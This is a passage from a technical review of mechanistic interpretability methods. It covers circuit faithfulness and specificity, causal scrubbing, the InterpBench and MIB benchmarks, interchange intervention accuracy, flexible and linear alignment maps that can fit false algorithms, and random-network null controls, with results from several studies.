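These results show that different sets of edges can do the same job, which isn't quite the same as having one mechanism. As further evidence, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from one band's prompts to another's. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time. But they report this for the layer where copying worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. Copying the residual stream there is practically the same as copying the output, so the result is weak evidence of how the model produced that output.

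A control experiment is more convincing, in which the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six models. In all six, circuits for the two rules overlapped much less than repeated circuits for the same rule (0.21 against 0.79), and the edges unique to one rule's circuit didn't help with the other rule. The method can therefore detect two entirely separate mechanisms, though the control doesn't show whether it would detect a subtler difference.

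The study also compared two ways of scoring a circuit. Edge-level scoring keeps only the selected edges. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, so information can also travel along edges that the search rejected. For the edges shared by all five groups in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 0.12 with edge-level scoring and about 0.97 with source-level scoring. In the smallest model, the two scores differed by 0.22.

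The gap is much smaller than 0.85 for complete circuits. ACDC's complete circuits already had an average edge-level accuracy of 0.88 to 0.96 in the four larger models, so source-level scoring could raise those averages by at most 0.12. Source-level scoring is most misleading for incomplete circuits, which it can make look almost perfect.

EAP-IG also looks worse on the copying task than on MIB. With the same number of edges as ACDC's circuits, its circuits had an accuracy of only 0.02 to 0.24. They needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC's to reach at least half of the full model's accuracy. Even when a method has a good benchmark average, its circuits therefore still need to be checked on the task being studied.

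### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass the usual tests and still be no more relevant to its own task than to others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components, then defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons instead of components.

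Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. The table shows the median reuse and the average gap.

| Method | Reuse, components | Reuse, neurons | Specificity gap, components | Specificity gap, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
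| RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, while circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. But ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects didn't affect that task at all. Another exception came when Li and Subramani ablated only the components that addition didn't share with another task. Addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

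The fixed size of the circuits may explain part of the result for components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so each example's circuit has 23 components. With EAP-IG, over 90% of the components in this model's circuits were MLP blocks. A circuit with that proportion contains at least 21 of the 26 blocks, so any two such circuits share at least 16, even if they are for different tasks. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would also be expected to damage every task. The main experiments used zero ablation, but Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

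They also found that a circuit's components depended more on the method than on the task. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A list of components from one method is therefore weak evidence about what makes a task distinctive.

### What a high score proves

The full network always has a faithfulness of 1, so a high score means little unless the circuit's size is also known. A common test, included in Seth and colleagues' toolkit, compares a circuit with random ones of the same size. Sparse circuits pass this test fairly easily, because randomly chosen edges rarely form a working path from input to output. Every circuit in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* outperformed all 100 of its random counterparts.

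A circuit can be more faithful than another of the same size and still do worse on new examples. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found this in some pairs of same-size circuits that came from the same method. For one group of circuits scored with zero ablation, the more faithful circuit in these misranked pairs did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Scoring the same circuits with a different ablation changed how often pairs were misranked and how large the gap was.

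At best, a high score proves that the circuit can produce the behaviour on the tested prompts when the rest of the network is in the state the ablation creates, not that the intact network relies on the circuit. In the OR network, a circuit with only B is perfectly faithful even if B is a backup that makes no difference while A is working. Testing necessity as well doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit can pass both tests if it contains the real mechanism along with many unrelated components.

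### Stricter tests

A faithfulness test checks which parts of the network are enough to reproduce a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal scrubbing, which requires researchers to specify both. The researchers then work out which activations they should be able to swap without changing the network's behaviour, and make those swaps at random.

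Suppose we hypothesise that a component detects whether a number is even. Replacing its activation on 4 with its activation on 10 should not change the output. If it does, the component must also carry other information that matters, such as the number's size. An ordinary faithfulness test would miss this because it doesn't replace activations inside the circuit. Causal scrubbing also replaces activations outside the circuit, since the hypothesis implies that they don't matter. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that developed the method, used it to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated text and how another model checks whether brackets are balanced.

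The full version treats every path through the network separately, so one component can receive different replacements on different paths. This quickly becomes impractical. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths through the 12 layers, not counting token positions. Miller and colleagues left path-based tests out of their experiments for this reason.

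Causal scrubbing has a version of the full-network problem too. If the hypothesis is that a component uses every detail of the input, the only permitted replacement is its activation on the same input, so the test can't fail. A good result is therefore informative only if the hypothesis permits many different replacements.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, kept the simpler definition of a circuit but replaced informal judgements with statistical tests. The tests check whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Of the six published circuits they tested, those that researchers had built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

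Given enough data, a strict test of whether a circuit matches the full model will reject almost any real circuit, so the size of the mismatch matters as well as whether the circuit passes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that, for two of the circuits it examines, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well they approximated the model. The docstring circuit passed the test for minimality, but that doesn't make it complete. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that its published version leaves out important computation at other token positions.

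## Tests with known answers and null controls

Researchers can test whether a method finds the right circuit by applying it to a network they built to have a known mechanism. They can't check a circuit this way in an ordinary network, because nobody knows its real mechanism. They can also apply the method where there is nothing to find, such as in a network with random weights, and see whether it still appears to find something.

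### Networks with a known circuit

Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024). A method could do well on them just by finding the parts that aren't zero, which would be no help in a trained network.

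Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks closer to ordinary ones to follow a chosen circuit. They built on interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, they replace a component's activation with its activation on another input, make the same swap in the program, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.

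This isn't strict enough, because other components can still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and component A should hold the result. A network could have A output 3x + 2, B output x and C output −x, and then add all three. Its output is always correct, and patching A always has the predicted effect. But if x is 1 and we patch B from a run where x is 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, even though B isn't in the circuit.

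Gupta and colleagues added a training penalty for any change in the output when they patch a component outside the circuit. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 networks trained this way. Of these, 85 follow small programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

They tested several circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC did significantly better than plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of the network to keep. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not clearly shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC, but a test on only 16 networks doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

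Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network on the indirect object task for their benchmark, MIB. The table shows how often each method ranked a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |
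| Attribution patching of components | 0.30 |

Exact patching did worse than guessing. The small number of examples can't explain this, because random errors would pull the score towards 0.5, not below it, so the ranking was probably wrong in some systematic way. Plain attribution patching did poorly on InterpBench but fairly well here. This table covers only one network, though, and the random ranking scored 0.44, which shows that luck can shift a score noticeably.

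### Whether these networks are realistic

Networks forced to follow a circuit may still differ from naturally trained ones. Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their networks are realistic. In the example they show, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a naturally trained network. They also ran ACDC on 11 tasks and ablated everything it rejected. After ablation, the accuracy of their networks tracked that of naturally trained networks more closely than the accuracy of Tracr's compiled networks did. This is good evidence of an improvement on Tracr, but two networks can have similar weight distributions and still compute very differently.

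The networks are also tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues reply that they are still useful as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the circuit here won't give faithful results in a large model. That is reasonable if the method fails because the circuit is hard to find, but it can also fail because the networks were trained in an unusual way. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until every patch had the right effect. Attribution patching may therefore look worse on InterpBench than it would on a normally trained network.

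Even the "known" circuit depends on the ablation method. Setting components outside the circuit to zero changed the output, but replacing them with their mean activations did not. The training only stops these components from carrying information that varies between inputs, so they can still contribute a constant.

A network trained normally on a task with a simple rule may learn a different rule. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures in which the ink was red exactly when the digit was large. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers changed one variable at a time, the classifiers disagreed with a rule based on the digits' shapes 50% of the time, because they had learned to use the colour.

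### Interchange intervention accuracy

Finding the right components doesn't establish what they compute. To test a hypothesis about that, researchers write down an algorithm, match one of its variables to part of an activation, and swap both between two inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

accuracy = (swaps with matching outputs) / (all swaps)

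Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if the sum is at least 10, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but take the carry from 30 + 47, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the output is 32.

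The network passes this trial only if patching the supposed carry also makes it answer 32. If it still answers 42, the patch missed the carry or the network doesn't use it. If it answers 77, the patch copied the whole answer.

The result depends heavily on which pairs of sums are tested. With random ones digits, 45% of sums have a carry of 1, so two random sums have the same carry about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.505). For those pairs, the algorithm predicts no change, so a patch that does nothing gets a perfect score. A fair test needs enough pairs for which the swap should change the answer.

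Interchange interventions can distinguish circuits that have the same faithfulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with the OR network, where a circuit containing only B is perfectly faithful. If A and B are both 0 and we patch A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components correctly predicts the result of every patch. This example is easy because we already know which patches to try.

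### MIB's causal-variable results

MIB's second track compares ways of locating such variables. For multiple-choice science questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. The researchers changed the options' order and their letters separately, so that swapping the position variable should give a different answer from swapping the letter variable. For addition, the variable to locate was the carry.

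The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, as a percentage. The first figure is the average over layers, and the figure in brackets is for the best layer.

| What they patched | Position | Letter | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 52 (66) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 52 (64) |
| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 84 (100) | 47 (61) |
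| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 41 (60) |
| The whole activation | 47 (72) | 68 (100) | 35 (46) |

The best results for the letter aren't very informative, because copying the whole residual stream late in the network copies the answer itself. The position is a better test, and there DAS beat copying the whole activation by 12 points in the best layer and 27 on average. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary neurons on all three variables.

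No method located the carry reliably. Llama may not use a carry in this form, or it may represent the carry in a way that these methods can't isolate. The 66% average is also ambiguous, because the algorithm could describe two thirds of the inputs perfectly or all of them imperfectly. To address this, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) groups inputs together when swapping activations between them has the effect the algorithm predicts. It then trains a classifier to recognise which inputs the algorithm fits.

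### Mappings that fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates an activation before swapping some of its coordinates, but researchers could use a more flexible mapping φ:

patched = φ⁻¹(φ(recipient), with some coordinates taken from φ(source))

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the alignment map φ, practically any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable and that different inputs always produce different activations. It also assumes that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

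The mixed coordinates can identify both the recipient and the source, so a flexible enough φ⁻¹ can convert each mixture into whichever activation makes the network give the predicted answer. The mapping works like a lookup table, and the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an answer.

This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the indirect object task on Pythia models, using a small neural network as the mapping. They reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

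One remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In Pythia-410M, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. For this reason, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear mappings. However, such a test can miss a variable that the network represents nonlinearly.

It also helps to test on sentences with names that were absent from the training sentences, where the flexible mapping did badly. Testing on new sentences that reused the training names wasn't enough, since the random networks passed that test. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that an optimiser can learn one that works on new inputs.

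### Linear mappings can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear mappings, too, can fit a false algorithm. The fit requires only one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output, even if the network never connects the two.

Suppose the first direction has a value d of −1 for men and +1 for women, and a second value, s, controls whether the verb is singular or plural. We can define new coordinates

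u = d

w = s − 5d

and then swap u while keeping w fixed. Changing d from −1 to +1 now forces s to change by 10. The sex of the subject appears to control the verb, but the mapping itself created the connection.

Patching along a single rotated direction can change s by at most half the difference in d. The misleading diagonal patch in the tiny network reached this limit. A general linear mapping can amplify the difference by any factor.

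Sutter and colleagues found a mapping in Pythia-1B for this nonsensical rule, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". They only had to add a linear transformation of two coordinates to the usual rotation.

The same kind of mapping also seemed to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations alone had failed. For example, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%.

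Later layers could have compensated for the loss, so this doesn't prove that the dimensions are irrelevant. In a further experiment, the researchers used the same difference between inputs to change the answer by amounts other than 10. Such changes have nothing to do with carrying, which makes the carry interpretation less plausible.

### Random networks as controls

A random-network control repeats the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If B random networks are tested and k of them score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

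p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a null control. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the neural network version, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, on untrained models.

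The researchers trained probes to detect whether film reviews were positive, using BERT and 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words and some of it survives processing by random weights.

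A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the locations of places from their names. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the output of the last randomised layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers beat the randomised ones by much less than they beat guessing.

These experiments tested what probes can decode, not the effects of patches. For patching, the best evidence of false discoveries in random networks comes from the flexible mappings. An ordinary patch between two prompts is harder to test on a random network, which usually has no meaningful gap between its clean and corrupted outputs. Random networks are most useful as a control for methods that involve training or search.

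Other controls, such as identity patches and unrelated source inputs, keep the trained network and change the patch. Patching random components tests whether the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

### Testing the roles of attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, combined several of these controls to test claims about what attention heads do. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the tasks involved arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Each head or group of heads faced up to four tests:

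1. Necessity: does removing it damage the task more than other tasks?
2. Decodability: can a probe read the type of task from its activation?
3. Reversal: after removal, does restoring its own activation repair the damage?
4. Transfer: does moving its activation to another prompt make the model perform the source prompt's operation?

The most detailed example is a group of five attention heads in Qwen that matter for adding and subtracting times. Removing them lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.88, a factor of about 6.5 in probability, and did much less damage to other tasks. Restoring one of these heads at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

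Quirke then copied this head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. The rise was larger, 1.34, when both prompts used the same operation. The patch therefore carried something about the source prompt in general, not the instruction to add.

Eight heads or groups passed the first three tests by acting on the prompt tokens, but none of them passed the fourth. For five, the patch had almost no effect or worked in the wrong direction. For the other three, the controls had effects similar to the patch's. These results cover only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 prompts per task and an incomplete set of confidence intervals.

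Transfer is the hardest test because the first three don't require the head to carry an operation. A head that helps the model track the prompt's format could be necessary and have a readable activation, and restoring that activation could undo the effect of removing the head. To pass the transfer test, the activation must have the same specific effect in different contexts, and that effect must be stronger than the control patches' effect.

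However, a head can fail this test and still have the proposed role, because the recipient prompt specifies another operation and other heads still carry that instruction. Quirke checked for this problem with a function vector, which raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task but had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite task. This test's results are good evidence that the first three tests don't establish transfer, but weaker evidence that these heads don't carry the operation.

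Transfer worked in a study where the recipient prompt contained little or no competing information. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used sequences of three words in which the third repeats either the first or the second. With only one example of the third word repeating the first, Llama-3.1-8B got 60% right. Patching one group of heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared words. In Gemma 2-2B, patches from prompts with different words were only about 69% as effective.

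With no examples, Gemma followed the first rule 1% of the time. Patching 16 of its 208 heads raised this to 56%, while patching random heads left it below 1%. Given the same recipient prompt, Gemma produced the first word or the second depending on the source prompt's rule, so the patch must have carried information that distinguished the rules.
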